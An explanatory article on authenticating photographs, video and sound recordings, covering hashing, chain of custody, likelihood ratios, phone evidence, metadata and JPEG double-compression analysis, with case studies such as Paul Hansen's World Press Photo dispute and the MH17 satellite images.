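# Authenticating Photographs, Video and Sound Recordings: What Forensic Practice Teaches in the Age of Generative AI

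## What authenticating a recording means

Authenticating a photograph, video or sound recording means establishing that it is what someone claims it is, including its source, date and completeness. Police, lawyers, insurers and journalists all ask for this work, which a forensic examiner carries out and reports on. It is almost as old as photography. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American body that writes guidance for forensic practitioners, traces it to 1851, when a clergyman, Levi Hill, was promoting a process for making daguerreotypes, an early kind of photograph, in colour. Marcus Root looked through a microscope and found that the colour had been added by hand.

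Synthetic media arrived in the 2020s. These are pictures, video or sound made wholly or partly by a generative model, which is software that learns from many examples and produces new ones. People now tend to reduce every doubt about a recording to "is it AI?", but this question covers only a small part of what an examiner may have to find out.

### Four questions

A file has integrity if it has not changed since a stated moment. The usual test is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from every bit of the file. Changing even one bit produces a different string, so two files with the same hash are for practical purposes identical. The test can detect only changes made after someone computed the first hash. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) warns examiners against confusing integrity with authentication, because a hash "cannot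 demonstrate the veracity of the scene depicted".

OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Authentication* (2021), a draft from the committees that prepare forensic standards in the United States, uses the term "source authentication" for determining which device made a picture. The evidence comes from the data that a camera stores with the picture and the noise that its sensor leaves in the image. OSAC points out that failing to link a picture to a camera does not prove that the camera didn't take it.

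The widest question, and the one clients usually care about, is whether a recording shows what someone claims it shows. This includes the date, the place, the people, and whatever happened just before the clip begins. Laboratories often answer only part of it. OSAC separates "content authentication", which looks for manipulation, from interpretation of the scene, which covers questions such as "What happened?" and "Where is the scene depicted?" SWGDE makes the same distinction. The two disagree about staging, where someone arranges a scene before filming it. OSAC excludes staging from authentication, while SWGDE lists it among the things to look for but adds that detecting it may take help from investigators who know the scene. Anyone reading a laboratory's report should therefore check which question the laboratory agreed to answer.

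Did AI generate it? A "no" leaves the other questions open.

Suppose a man films a flooded street on his phone in March 2019, and seven years later somebody posts the clip as footage of last night's storm. An examiner who obtains the phone finds the original file, and its hash matches one that the man's backup service computed in 2019. The sensor noise points to that phone, and no AI was involved. The claim is still false because the clip shows a different storm. If the examiner has only the posted clip, its hash no longer matches the original because the site recompressed the video, so the file has lost its integrity even though the scene is the same. Conversely, someone who generates a picture of a flood and hashes it immediately has a file with perfect integrity that shows an event that never happened.

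### Why examiners compare explanations

Finding no traces of editing does not prove a recording genuine. A careful forger may have left none, or a messaging service may have destroyed them by recompressing the file. SWGDE accepts that a trained practitioner will miss some manipulations of a single image, and holds that a thorough examination can at most establish that manipulation is unlikely. Finding such traces can support a stronger conclusion. In one of SWGDE's worked examples, part of one picture in a series has the blocky pattern of JPEG compression, and its lighting, scale and depth of field do not match the rest of the picture. The analyst concludes that the picture appears to be manipulated.

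Because forensic examiners cannot prove what is true, they assess how well each of two rival explanations accounts for their findings. The UK Forensic Science Regulator's guidance, *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, calls for at least one pair of mutually exclusive propositions, typically the prosecution's and the defence's.

How much a finding supports one explanation depends heavily on which alternative it is compared with. Suppose a video's stored date is 14 June, the day its owner says he shot it. An examiner would expect that date if he is telling the truth, but also if he shot the video in May and set the phone's clock forward to deceive, so the date doesn't help distinguish those two explanations. It is strong evidence against the suggestion that he honestly mixed up his days. SWGDE's sample pair, "the image is authentic" and "the image is not authentic",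 is rather loose for this purpose, since an image can fail to be authentic in many ways and each would leave different traces.

The examiner assesses how strongly the findings support one proposition over the other, but gives no opinion on the propositions themselves. This is the rule in the European guideline on forensic reports, as summarized by NIST, the American standards institute. Judging how probable it is that a video is fake also requires weighing the witnesses, the motives and everything else in the case, which is outside the examiner's task.

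### The numbers that describe a method

Five measures are commonly used to report how well a method works. The examples assume software that examines 10,000 videos, of which 100 are synthetic. It flags 90 of the synthetic videos and 495 of the genuine ones as synthetic, and each of these flags is called a "positive".

| Measure | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of cases without the property that the method wrongly reports as having it | 495 of 9,900 genuine videos flagged: 5% |
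| False negative rate | Share of cases with the property that the method misses | 10 of 100 synthetic videos missed: 10% |
| Base rate | How common the property is among the items before any test | 100 of 10,000 videos are synthetic: 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable a finding is under one explanation than under its rival | A flag has a 90% chance if the video is synthetic and 5% if it is genuine: 18 |
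| AUC | Chance that the method scores a random fake above a random genuine item | The fake gets the higher score in 9 of 10 random pairs: 0.9 (guessing gives 0.5) |

People often forget the base rate. Of the 585 videos the software in the example flags, only 90, or about 15%, are synthetic. If the same software were run on a collection that is half synthetic, about 95% of its flags would be right. Its error rates and its likelihood ratio of 18 are the same in both collections, so an examiner can report a likelihood ratio without knowing how common fakes are. Converting that ratio into the probability that a particular video is fake requires some view of the base rate or of the other evidence.

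AUC (area under the curve) has a different weakness. Suppose a method gives two fakes scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and two genuine items scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a fake and a genuine item, so the AUC is 0.75. If the user calls everything above 0.5 fake, the method misses one of the two fakes. If the user lowers the threshold to 0.3, it misses neither. The AUC is 0.75 either way, so a buyer cannot learn from a high AUC in a sales brochure how often the product will be wrong at the setting the buyer uses.

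The meaning of a false positive rate also depends on what the study counts as a positive. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), an experiment in which 24 people judged whether videos really showed the person named, reports a false positive rate of 26.68%. The study treats "authentic" as the positive, so this is the share of manipulated clips that viewers accepted as real. A reader used to detection software would take it for the share of genuine clips that viewers wrongly rejected, which was about 12%.

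### What generative models changed

A fake picture that a model generates from a written description has no original to compare it with. Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, recalls in Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* that judges once often required a photograph's negative. For a long time, exposing a digital fake also tended to depend on finding the picture behind it. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) describes a case from 2018. Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, tore up a shooting target in a video for *Teen Vogue*, and somebody circulated a version in which she was tearing up the US Constitution. Fact-checkers exposed the fake quickly, largely because the genuine picture was already circulating widely and was still available at its source.

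Forgery also takes less skill and money than it used to. Chesney and Citron describe a *New York Times* reporter who used a program called FakeApp to put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt. He needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt, the result was only "semi-realistic", and he had to bring in someone with experience to make a good one. Today a user can get a convincing picture from a one-sentence prompt. Examiners have long asked whether anyone with access to the imagery had the skill, time, hardware and software to manipulate it, and SWGDE still suggests doing so. Those questions excluded nearly everybody when a good forgery took days of expert work, but they now exclude very few people.

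Many phones merge several exposures into one picture, remove noise and sharpen edges before saving it, and some use trained models to fill in detail. An "unedited" phone picture is therefore one that nobody has altered since the phone saved it. AI may have played a part in such a picture even when it shows nothing false about the scene, so rather than asking whether AI was involved at all, an examiner does better to ask whether the processing could have changed the detail that matters, such as a number plate or a distant face.

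### What they did not change

People can mislead without AI by staging a scene, putting a false caption on a real picture, or cutting a clip of a fight so that it starts after the first punch. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that most of the disinformation in Sudan's civil war has been false text or genuine material taken out of context, and that only a limited amount came from AI.

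It is less clear whether the older methods do as much harm. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fabricated scandals about an innocent politician. The fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, whether they were made with AI or by ordinary editing, but text-only fakes did not. *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, compared an AI fake, a crude edit and a genuine video in a false context, all carrying the same false message. Participants found the AI fake and the crude edit hard to believe, yet both still misled them, but it was the AI fake that lowered their opinion of the politician. Dan's result deserves somewhat more weight because the study was larger and used several different messages. Neither study gives an examiner reason to be less careful once AI is ruled out.

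### The liar's dividend

Besides the danger that a fake will pass for genuine, Chesney and Citron drew attention to what they named the liar's dividend, the benefit a dishonest person gets from calling a genuine recording fake because everyone knows that fakes exist. By their reasoning, the dividend grows as campaigners teach the public about fakes, because false denials become more plausible.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested this in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians (two Democrats and two Republicans) had said something insensitive or embarrassing. All five experiments presented the scandals as text, and two also showed some participants the video. In four experiments, participants then saw either no response from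 the politician or one of two false denials. One denial stressed how hard it has become to know what is true. The other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Against text, the uncertainty denial raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across the four experiments, and the rallying denial raised it by 0.21. Political psychologists call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Opposition softened even among supporters of the other party. Against video, three of the four tests found no benefit. The exception was the rallying denial in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

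Schiff and colleagues offer several explanations for that exception. The experiment came just after an election, and the share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% in the first experiment to 8%. They also admit that the text and video conditions are not quite comparable, because the politician had to allege a deepfake in the video condition but only had to call the story false in the text condition. It is not obvious that AI contributes much to the dividend. In a fifth experiment, which used only text, the uncertainty denial worked better than an apology, but not measurably better than a plain "I didn't say it". In another, where the gain was small to begin with, a fact-check after the denial eliminated it.

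All of this data predates the spread of cheap synthetic video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, ran a test in early 2024 and did find a dividend for video. They showed 182 German participants a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech, together with the allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants who then read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at 4.39 or 4.07 out of 7, depending on the clip. Those who read an apology gave 2.97 or 3.01. The gap is large, but some of it may reflect the harm done by apologizing, since an apology is also a confession. Schiff and colleagues had compared denying a video with staying silent. Grohmann and colleagues did not test silence, so the two results do not really contradict each other. A stronger belief that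 the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the effect Grohmann and colleagues found.

Outside the laboratory, denying a genuine recording can fail badly. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a genuine leaked recording of him and two others had been made with AI. Mohamed coded 105 of the most-liked comments under his post and found that 91.4% distrusted him and 1.9% believed him. These were popular comments on one platform, not a representative sample of Sudanese opinion. Many commenters drew on what they knew of his reputation, but the most common argument was that the recording was too intricate for AI, with inside jokes, local slang and people talking over one another. That was a fair argument in 2023, but it gets weaker as voice models improve.

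*Artificial Doubt* (2025), an opinion article in the National Law Review, predicts that defendants will make the same denial in court, raising "AI fakery" as reasonable doubt even where it makes little sense. An examiner can respond by asking which part of the recording is allegedly false, who had access to it, and when. The answers provide a rival explanation to compare with the findings. Without such details, the claim that a recording "could be AI" doesn't imply any particular trace, so no examination can count against it.

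## Securing the original file and the device it came from

Before studying what a recording shows, an examiner has to obtain the best surviving version of it and keep that version from changing. The image authentication manual of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) follows a similar order. It covers the data surrounding a file, the file's structure and its metadata before the picture itself, according to *How To Do Context Analysis of Digital Images in Amped Authenticate*, a Forensic Focus article about a commercial tool.

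### The first steps

1. Write down the claim and its rivals. "Ben's phone recorded this clip at the warehouse on 3 May" gives an examiner something to test, and so does "Ben recorded it there a month earlier". SWGDE also wants examiners to see little that is irrelevant to the task. A case manager can reword the request so that the examiner learns which part of the picture is in dispute but not, for example, that the suspect has a criminal record.

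2. Ask for the first-generation file, meaning the one that the camera or recorder wrote, and ask how it reached the person handing it over. Witnesses tend to forward recordings through a messaging app, which produces a platform copy, a version that the service has recompressed and stripped of data. Even a direct export from a phone can convert a picture to another format. Ask for the other pictures taken at the same time too, because a forger finds it harder to alter a whole series consistently.

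3. Copy the file without altering it, store the original, and work only on the copy. For a disk or memory card, examiners use a write blocker, which lets a computer read the data but stops it from writing anything back.

4. Compute a hash while making the copy and another afterwards, and check that they match.

5. Log every transfer. This log is the chain of custody. It identifies the item, gives the date and time of each handover, and names everyone who took possession, with signatures.

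SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection*, finalized in November 2025, advises collectors who receive a file by email or download to keep the original email or the complete link and to hash the material on receipt, because download links often expire and the other side may not be able to fetch the file again.

### What a hash establishes

SHA-256, a widely used hash algorithm, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible results, so two different files have a negligible chance of matching by accident.

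Researchers have deliberately constructed pairs of different files with the same hash, known as collisions, for two older algorithms, MD5 and SHA-1. To exploit a collision, a forger has to prepare both files together and get one of them hashed before swapping in the other. Matching the hash of a file the forger did not prepare is far harder. SWGDE recommends hashing evidence with more than one algorithm, since a pair built to collide under one should still have different hashes under another.

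Even a perfect hash algorithm cannot reveal edits made before the first hash was computed. Someone who controls both the file and the only record of its hash can also edit the file later and record a new value, so it is sensible to send the hash to the opposing party on the day it is computed.

### The Texas informant

The chain of custody has the same limitation, because it begins when an investigator receives the item. Investigators have to rely on the word of the person who supplied the item for what happened to it before then, and in a recent federal case in Texas that person was an informant.

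The case, *United States v. Hernandez* in the Western District of Texas, appears in a memo in the papers for the May meeting of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which considers changes to the US federal courts' evidence rules. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, had asked federal judges whether anyone had challenged a recording or photograph before them as a deepfake. Of the 931 who responded, 15 said yes, and one of them named this case.

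An informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. The government later moved to dismiss that person's case without explaining why, and the court never ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. The details came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing on 21 January 2026, when it was already beyond dispute that the evidence was false.

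The public record does not show how the false material was made or whether any forensic examination detected it, so the case can't count as a success or failure for any method, or even as a confirmed use of AI. But it does show that false material can lead to an indictment without any sign of the problem appearing on the docket of that prosecution. Estimates of fabricated evidence based on court rulings will miss cases like this one. For investigators, the lesson is to ask an informant for the recording device along with the file, on the same day.

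### Copying a phone before its data expires

Phones complicate the procedure because the copying software has to communicate with the phone while the phone is running. According to SWGDE's *Best Practices for Mobile Device Evidence Collection & Preservation Handling and Acquisition* (2025), no write blocker exists for phones themselves. The examiner may also have to install a small program on the phone, which leaves traces that the examiner should record in the notes.

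A phone also keeps writing data by itself, so two successive copies of its storage can have different hashes. This is normal, although an opposing lawyer may present it as evidence of tampering. The examiner can hash each copy when making it and then compare the hashes of individual files. An unaltered photograph should have the same hash in both copies.

Whoever seizes the phone should photograph the screen, including the displayed time, because the clock may be wrong. They should then cut the phone off from networks so nobody can erase it remotely. Airplane mode may leave Wi-Fi and Bluetooth running, so examiners often use a Faraday bag, a pouch that blocks radio signals. The phone uses more power in the bag as it searches for a signal, and a charging cable running out of the bag can let signals in, so the power source has to go inside too. If the phone is already off, whoever seizes it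 should leave it off.

If the device is on, the examiner has to work quickly. A phone that someone has unlocked since it last started yields much more data than one that has just restarted, and some models restart automatically after a period without use. SWGDE's *Position on Timely Preservation via Digital Acquisition* (2025) warns that some system logs overwrite themselves within hours or days, and that messages, media files and location records can also expire. The lost data might have cleared a suspect, for instance by showing that malicious software was responsible. Hyde's *Data Preservation on Mobile Devices* calls the routine of bagging a phone and copying it later in the laboratory obsolete.

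### What the source device can reveal

The phone itself may show whether the video dated 14 June, discussed earlier, was really shot in May with the clock set forward. Many cameras number their files in sequence. If the disputed video is number 4127, and 4126 and 4128 are both from May, the June date looks wrong. Gaps in the numbering mean little, since people often delete pictures. Some phones name files by date instead, in which case the examiner can look at the order in which the phone added items to its camera roll.

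The main phone operating systems keep a database of pictures and videos, which can record when the camera took an item, when the item arrived on the phone, and which app saved it. If someone claims to have photographed a crash, but the database shows that a web browser saved the file two days later, the discrepancy needs an explanation. A skilled person with full control of a phone can alter these entries, but would also have to make the thumbnails, system logs and backups match.

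Records that the device's owner cannot alter are stronger evidence. A cloud service may hold a copy with its own upload time, and a paired tablet, computer or watch may hold data that is no longer on the phone. Network logs can link an account to a location. *Ensuring Digital Integrity* (Hruska, 2026) describes an Iowa case, *State v. Akok*, in which disputed Facebook messages came from a university hospital's internet address while the defendant was a patient there.

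### A threat that is missing from the phone

Suppose Ana shows the police a screenshot of a text message in which Ben, her former partner, threatens her at 21:14 on 3 May. An examiner copies Ana's phone and finds no such message in its database.

Ana may have invented the threat. Hruska describes apps that create a fake conversation for the user to capture, and notes that the screenshots look identical to real ones. But Ana may also have deleted a real message, the phone may have been set to delete old ones, or the threat may have arrived through another app. The copying tool may also have missed the message. The examiner can check for this with a second tool or by scrolling through the conversation on the phone.

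How much the missing entry counts depends on these alternatives. Say the phone keeps messages indefinitely and Ana insists that she deleted nothing. An examiner might then give a real message a 5% chance of being missing, against nearly 100% for an invented one, a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of invention. If the phone deletes messages after 30 days and the police copied it in July, the entry would be missing either way and the ratio is about 1. (The percentages are only illustrative.)

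The database can narrow this down further, because many databases number their entries in order and do not reuse the numbers. If entry 8401 is from 21:02 and the next surviving entry, from 21:30, is 8403, an entry between them is missing. That fits Ana's account if she now remembers deleting the message, although the gap does not show what the message said. If the next entry is 8402, deletion from this database is unlikely to explain the message's absence. A backup from that night would be better evidence because it might contain the message's text.

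The examiner should also check when the phone saved the screenshot and whether an editing app was involved. Finding no sign of editing doesn't rule out a fake-conversation app, because someone can take an unedited screenshot of an invented chat. The examiner should therefore also check which apps were installed and any record of their use.

Records that Ana could not have changed are better still, such as Ben's phone and his phone company's log of texts to her number. In *State v. Brown*, a murder and robbery case that Hruska discusses, the defendant deleted Facebook messages before officers seized his phone. An investigator served search warrants on Facebook for the defendant's account and those of two people he had written to, and Facebook produced certified copies. An examiner who assumed the messages were fake because they were missing from the phone would have been wrong.

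The opposite mistake is also possible, because other apps let a user send a text that appears to come from any chosen number. If somebody had impersonated Ben this way, Ana's phone would contain a genuine entry for a message he never sent. Checking his phone and his company's log could reveal that.

### A genuine file of a false scene

Someone can generate a picture, display it on a good monitor and photograph the monitor with a phone. The checks on the file and the device all pass because the phone really did take the photograph. The camera app writes the file, numbers it in sequence and stores the correct time, and the image has that phone's sensor noise. A camera that signs its pictures at the moment of capture would sign this one too.

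Photographing a fake image on a screen can leave traces. The screen's pixel grid may interfere with the grid in the camera's sensor and produce wavy bands known as moiré, or the glass may reflect the room. Some phones save a second or two of video around each photograph, which may show the edge of the monitor. The camera roll may contain failed attempts, and the location record may place the phone in a flat when the picture shows a roadside. A careful forger can avoid most of these traces, so it is useful to follow SWGDE's advice on staged scenes and compare the picture with the real place, or with other people's pictures of it. Sound can be faked in the same way, since anyone can play a cloned voice through a loudspeaker and record it on an ordinary phone.

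### Devices that nobody can open or will hand over

Often there is no device to examine, or the examiner cannot get into it. Removing a phone's memory chip rarely helps, because modern phones encrypt their files individually, and when SWGDE issued its guidance in August 2025 there was no method for decrypting data extracted that way. Taking a phone to a forensic laboratory can make it harder to get into because, as Hyde points out, Apple's Stolen Device Protection requires extra security checks away from places the owner visits regularly.

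An owner may also refuse to hand over the device. Refusal is weak evidence of forgery, since a person with a genuine recording may have other things on the phone to hide. The examiner needs legal authority in any case, such as a warrant, a court order or the owner's consent.

SWGDE argues that copying a phone is less intrusive than searching it, and that investigators can preserve the data first and seek permission to look later. It cites a New Jersey ruling that police could seize a rubbish bag without a warrant but needed one to search it. This is a reasonable argument for making a sealed copy before data disappears, but a phone can hold years of someone's private life, and SWGDE concedes that some copying tools display interpreted data as they work. Investigators can offer a cooperative witness a narrower copy, limited to the disputed item, its database entries and the files around it,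 though this might miss an app used to fake conversations.

### When only a platform copy exists

If no better version turns up, SWGDE accepts that the examiner may have to decline the work or report limited results. The examiner should still hash the downloaded copy and record the web address and time of download. Missing metadata should not be treated as evidence that the copy is fake, because platforms routinely remove it from genuine and fake recordings alike.

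A platform copy can disprove some claims. If reliable platform records show that a clip was uploaded on 2 March, the clip cannot show a storm on 9 March. The examiner can also look for anything in the scene that conflicts with the claimed time and place, a check the ENFSI manual calls context analysis. Other recipients may have less compressed copies, and the platform may disclose the account and internet address behind the upload if a court orders it to.

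If someone later produces a supposed original, the examiner can upload it to the same platform from a test account and compare the result with the disputed copy. A close match supports the claim that the copy came from that file, as long as the platform has not changed how it processes uploads since the copy was posted. Without an original, the examiner might report that the clip was online by 2 March and that nothing visible conflicts with the claimed location, but that editing before the upload cannot be ruled out from the copy alone.

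## Reading metadata, file structure and compression

A camera or program that writes a photo or video file stores the picture along with settings, dates, the tables needed to decode the image, and often a small preview. Different makers arrange these parts differently, so an examiner can check whether a file is consistent with the claimed device, even when the device itself is unavailable.

### What a file contains

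Most of a photograph's metadata follows a standard called Exif, which has fields for the camera's make and model, the exposure, the date and sometimes the location. Editing programs often add a block called XMP, which can include a history of saves. Many cameras also embed a thumbnail. If someone crops a picture in a program that doesn't update the thumbnail, the part they removed may still be visible there.

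Dates are easy to misread. Exif normally gives the camera's local time, and older cameras store no time zone with it. The main date field in an MP4 video is supposed to be in Universal Time, so a clip shot in New York at 23:30 on 14 June can carry the date 15 June without anyone having altered it.

*Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015), by Bellingcat, a group that investigates with publicly available material, includes a typical metadata listing for one of the ministry's pictures. The file measured 900 by 600 pixels, came from Photoshop CS5 for Windows at 75% quality, and had an identifier linking it to an earlier document. An examiner can conclude from this that someone saved the picture in Photoshop, but not whether they pasted in a missile launcher or just shrank the picture and added a caption.

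A video file is a container of blocks, known as boxes or atoms. One holds the compressed pictures and sound, and another holds an index that a player uses to find each frame. Phones commonly write the index last because they can't complete it until the recording stops. Programs that prepare video for the web often move it to the front so that playback can start before the download finishes. Some programs also add a tag that identifies them. FFmpeg, a free video converter used inside many other products, often writes one beginning "Lavf".

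### Comparing a file with reference files

When testing the claim that Ben's phone recorded a clip at the warehouse on 3 May, the examiner obtains a phone of the same model, running the same versions of the operating system and camera app, and records several clips at different settings as reference files. The examiner then compares their resolution, frame rate, compression format, metadata fields and order of blocks with those of the disputed clip. For a photograph, the examiner also compares the compression tables and the size of the thumbnail.

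Suppose every reference clip has its index at the end, while the disputed clip has it at the front and carries an FFmpeg tag. The camera app probably did not write the disputed file in its present form. Ben may have edited the clip, or merely converted it so that a lawyer could play it. The examiner can test the innocent explanation by converting a reference clip the same way and checking whether the result has the same structure as the disputed clip.

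A software update can change the structure of the files a phone writes, so an examiner who compares a recording with files from the wrong software version may mistake a genuine recording for an altered one. A close match supports the claimed model and software, but thousands of other phones write files with the same structure, and a careful forger can imitate it.

The check is much stronger when the device is available. In the Dutch investigation into the 2014 downing of flight MH17 over Ukraine, a resident who had taken two pictures of a smoke trail from his balcony handed over his Nikon camera and its memory card. The Netherlands Public Prosecution Service (2021) reported that the metadata gave their times as 16:25:41 and 16:25:48. The Netherlands Forensic Institute found no signs of manipulation and established that the files were in consecutive order.

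### How JPEG compression works

JPEG is the most common format for photographs online. A program saves a JPEG in these steps:

1. It separates brightness from colour, and often reduces the resolution of the colour because people notice that loss less.
2. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. It converts the 64 values in each block into 64 frequency coefficients, using a calculation called the discrete cosine transform (DCT). One coefficient represents the block's average brightness. The others measure how strongly the block varies in coarser or finer patterns.
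4. It divides each coefficient by a number called the quantization step and rounds the result to a whole number. With a step of 5, a coefficient of 43 becomes 8.6, which rounds to 9. A viewer later multiplies 9 by 5 and gets 45, so the original 43 is lost.
5. It packs the whole numbers tightly, without further loss, and stores them with the table of 64 steps.

Larger steps in a JPEG's quantization table produce smaller files and worse pictures. Camera makers and software companies choose different tables, so the table in a file can be evidence against a claimed source. If a picture supposedly came straight from a camera but has a table that Photoshop uses and the camera does not, the mismatch needs an explanation.

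### Why saving twice leaves traces

Suppose a program saves a picture with a step of 5 for one of the 64 frequencies. When someone opens the file, every coefficient at that frequency is a multiple of 5. They then save the picture again with a step of 3.

| Coefficient after the first save | Divided by 3 | Whole number in the second file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 3 |
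| 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 6.67 | 7 |
| 25 | 8.33 | 8 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |

Nothing lands on 1, 4, 6 or 9. An examiner can see this in a histogram, a chart of how many blocks have each value. For a picture saved once, the bars usually fall away smoothly on both sides of zero. Here the chart has gaps in a pattern that repeats every five bars. (In a real picture a few blocks stray into the gaps, because the program rounds the pixels to whole numbers between the two saves.)

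The same reasoning works for any pair of steps. If the first step is *q*₁ and the second is *q*₂, the number of values from the first save that end up at the whole number *b* is

⌊(*q*₂/*q*₁)(*b* + ½)⌋ − ⌈(*q*₂/*q*₁)(*b* − ½)⌉ + 1,

apart from exact ties in rounding. The first pair of brackets means rounding down and the second means rounding up. For steps of 5 and 3, the formula gives 0 when *b* is 1 and 1 when *b* is 2, as in the table. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (2021) uses a count of this kind to explain why some bars are empty.

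The file contains only the table from the last save, as *Block-level Double JPEG Compression Detection for Image Forgery Localization* (2020) points out, so an examiner has to infer the earlier table from the histogram. The difficulty depends on the order of the saves. If the first step is 3 and the second is 5, no bar is empty. The bars at 3 and 6 receive one earlier value each, while those at 1, 2, 4 and 5 receive two, and this uneven pattern is harder to recognize. If the steps are 3 and then 9, every bar receives exactly three values and the pattern disappears. This is why *Deep Multi-scale Discriminative Networks for Double JPEG Compression Forensics* (2019) describes the traces as easily concealed when the first save had the higher quality, as it does when a good phone picture goes through a messaging service.

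Saving twice with the same table barely changes the histogram, since multiples of 5 divided by 5 are already whole numbers. *Double JPEG Compression Detection by Exploring the Correlations in DCT Domain* (2018) therefore treats saves at equal and unequal quality as separate problems. Counting many saves is even harder. *DCT-domain Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Multiple JPEG Compression Classification* (2017) cites one method that could detect at most four compressions and another with results for up to three.

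Even a clear trace of a second save doesn't prove deception, because people also resave pictures when they rotate them, brighten them or shrink them for email.

### Finding an inserted region

The traces become more useful when they differ within one picture. Suppose a forger opens a street scene that a camera saved with a step of 5, pastes in a car from an uncompressed picture, and saves the result with a step of 3. The street has been compressed twice and has gaps at 1, 4, 6 and 9, while the car's blocks can have any of those values because they have been compressed only once.

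A car pasted in from another JPEG can stand out too. Its old 8-by-8 grid will probably not line up with the street's, so the second save divides the car into different blocks from the first. This largely destroys the regular gaps in the car's histogram but leaves them in the street's. A program can examine the picture area by area and map where the pattern breaks down.

This method has no single error rate. *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts* illustrates the gaps with a picture saved at quality 70 and then at 90, an order that favours detection. An error rate measured on such pictures would be of little use for a picture that a phone saved at 95 and a platform recompressed at 70. An examiner should look for tests that closely match the questioned picture in quality settings, later processing and the size of the inserted region.

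Size matters because each block supplies only one value per frequency. Say that 30% of the blocks in a singly compressed area have a value that would be missing after two saves. A number plate 24 pixels wide and 8 high covers three blocks, and the chance that none of them has such a value is 0.7³, or 34%. The plate would then look no different from its surroundings. For a face 24 pixels square, which covers nine blocks, the chance falls to 4%. (The 30% is only illustrative. Using several frequencies reduces the risk, but neighbouring blocks tend to resemble each other, which raises it.)

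### Error level analysis and Paul Hansen's photograph

Error level analysis is a simpler technique that became popular because free websites offer it. The software saves a JPEG again at a known quality, subtracts the new version from the old one, and brightens the difference to make it visible. In theory, a pasted area will change by a different amount from the rest of the image because it has a different compression history.

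But the amount of change also depends on what is in the picture. Sharp edges and fine texture usually change more than a smooth sky, and brightening or sharpening one area can make it stand out even if nobody has added anything. The user has to judge by eye whether a bright patch is brighter than it should be.

In 2013 this led to a public accusation against the Swedish photographer Paul Hansen, whose picture of a funeral procession in Gaza City had won the World Press Photo of the Year award for 2012. Neal Krawetz, a computer scientist who runs the error level analysis site FotoForensics, declared the picture a composite. PetaPixel's *Forensics Analyst Claims That the World Press Photo Winner is a Composite* (2013) reports that people in the middle looked much brighter in his error level analysis. He also argued that the light on the faces did not match the position of the sun. His most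 specific evidence was the Photoshop save history. Imaging Resource's *Was winning photo faked with Photoshop?* (2013) reports that Krawetz took this history to show that Hansen had added two more raw files (unprocessed data from the camera's sensor) on 4 January 2013, shortly before the contest deadline.

World Press Photo gave Hansen's raw file to independent experts. Eduard de Kam found that some areas of the photo were lighter and others darker than in the raw file, but every pixel was in the same place. Hany Farid and Kevin Connor found retouching of colour and tone but no significant manipulation. Burrell (2013), in *World Press Photo winner cleared after 'forensic examination'*, quotes their view that error level analysis "frequently misidentifies authentic photos as altered" and also misses altered ones. They gave no rate for either mistake in the passages he quotes. They also thought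 Krawetz had misunderstood Photoshop's metadata.

Hansen said he had developed the same raw file at different densities and layered the results. This accounts for the save history, because several entries for raw files can come from a single photograph. Krawetz replied that this was what he had meant by a composite. The word can loosely include that, but Krawetz had originally claimed that Hansen took a series of photographs and "combined a few pictures", and the comparison with the raw file refuted that. World Press Photo's *Verification process* now requires entrants who reach the later rounds to provide files as recorded by the camera.

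### The satellite pictures of flight MH17

Russia's defence ministry published satellite pictures four days after a missile destroyed flight MH17 and killed 298 people. It said they showed that Ukrainian Buk missile launchers had left their base and were in position nearby on the day of the crash. In May 2015 Bellingcat reported that its analysis "clearly and undoubtedly" showed that the pictures had false dates and had been altered with Photoshop.

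Part of that case rested on error level analysis. Bellingcat assumed that everything in an unaltered picture "should present roughly the same error levels", which is wrong for the reasons above. It checked a similar cloud on Google Earth and vehicles in another of the ministry's pictures, and found no significant differences in either. But two comparisons cannot establish how often an innocent satellite picture would look suspicious, especially since the Google Earth picture had its own compression history. Bellingcat was also inconsistent about the clouds. Its analysis dismissed the cloud on the left as a harmless effect of brightness and contrast, but its summary said it was highly probable that someone had added clouds on both sides.

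The German image analyst Jens Kriese told *Der Spiegel* that a Photoshop tag "doesn't prove anything", in an interview quoted by Sputnik (2015). His objection is sound, although Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an obvious interest in the dispute. Sputnik also reported that Krawetz had dissociated himself from Bellingcat's analysis, which had used his website.

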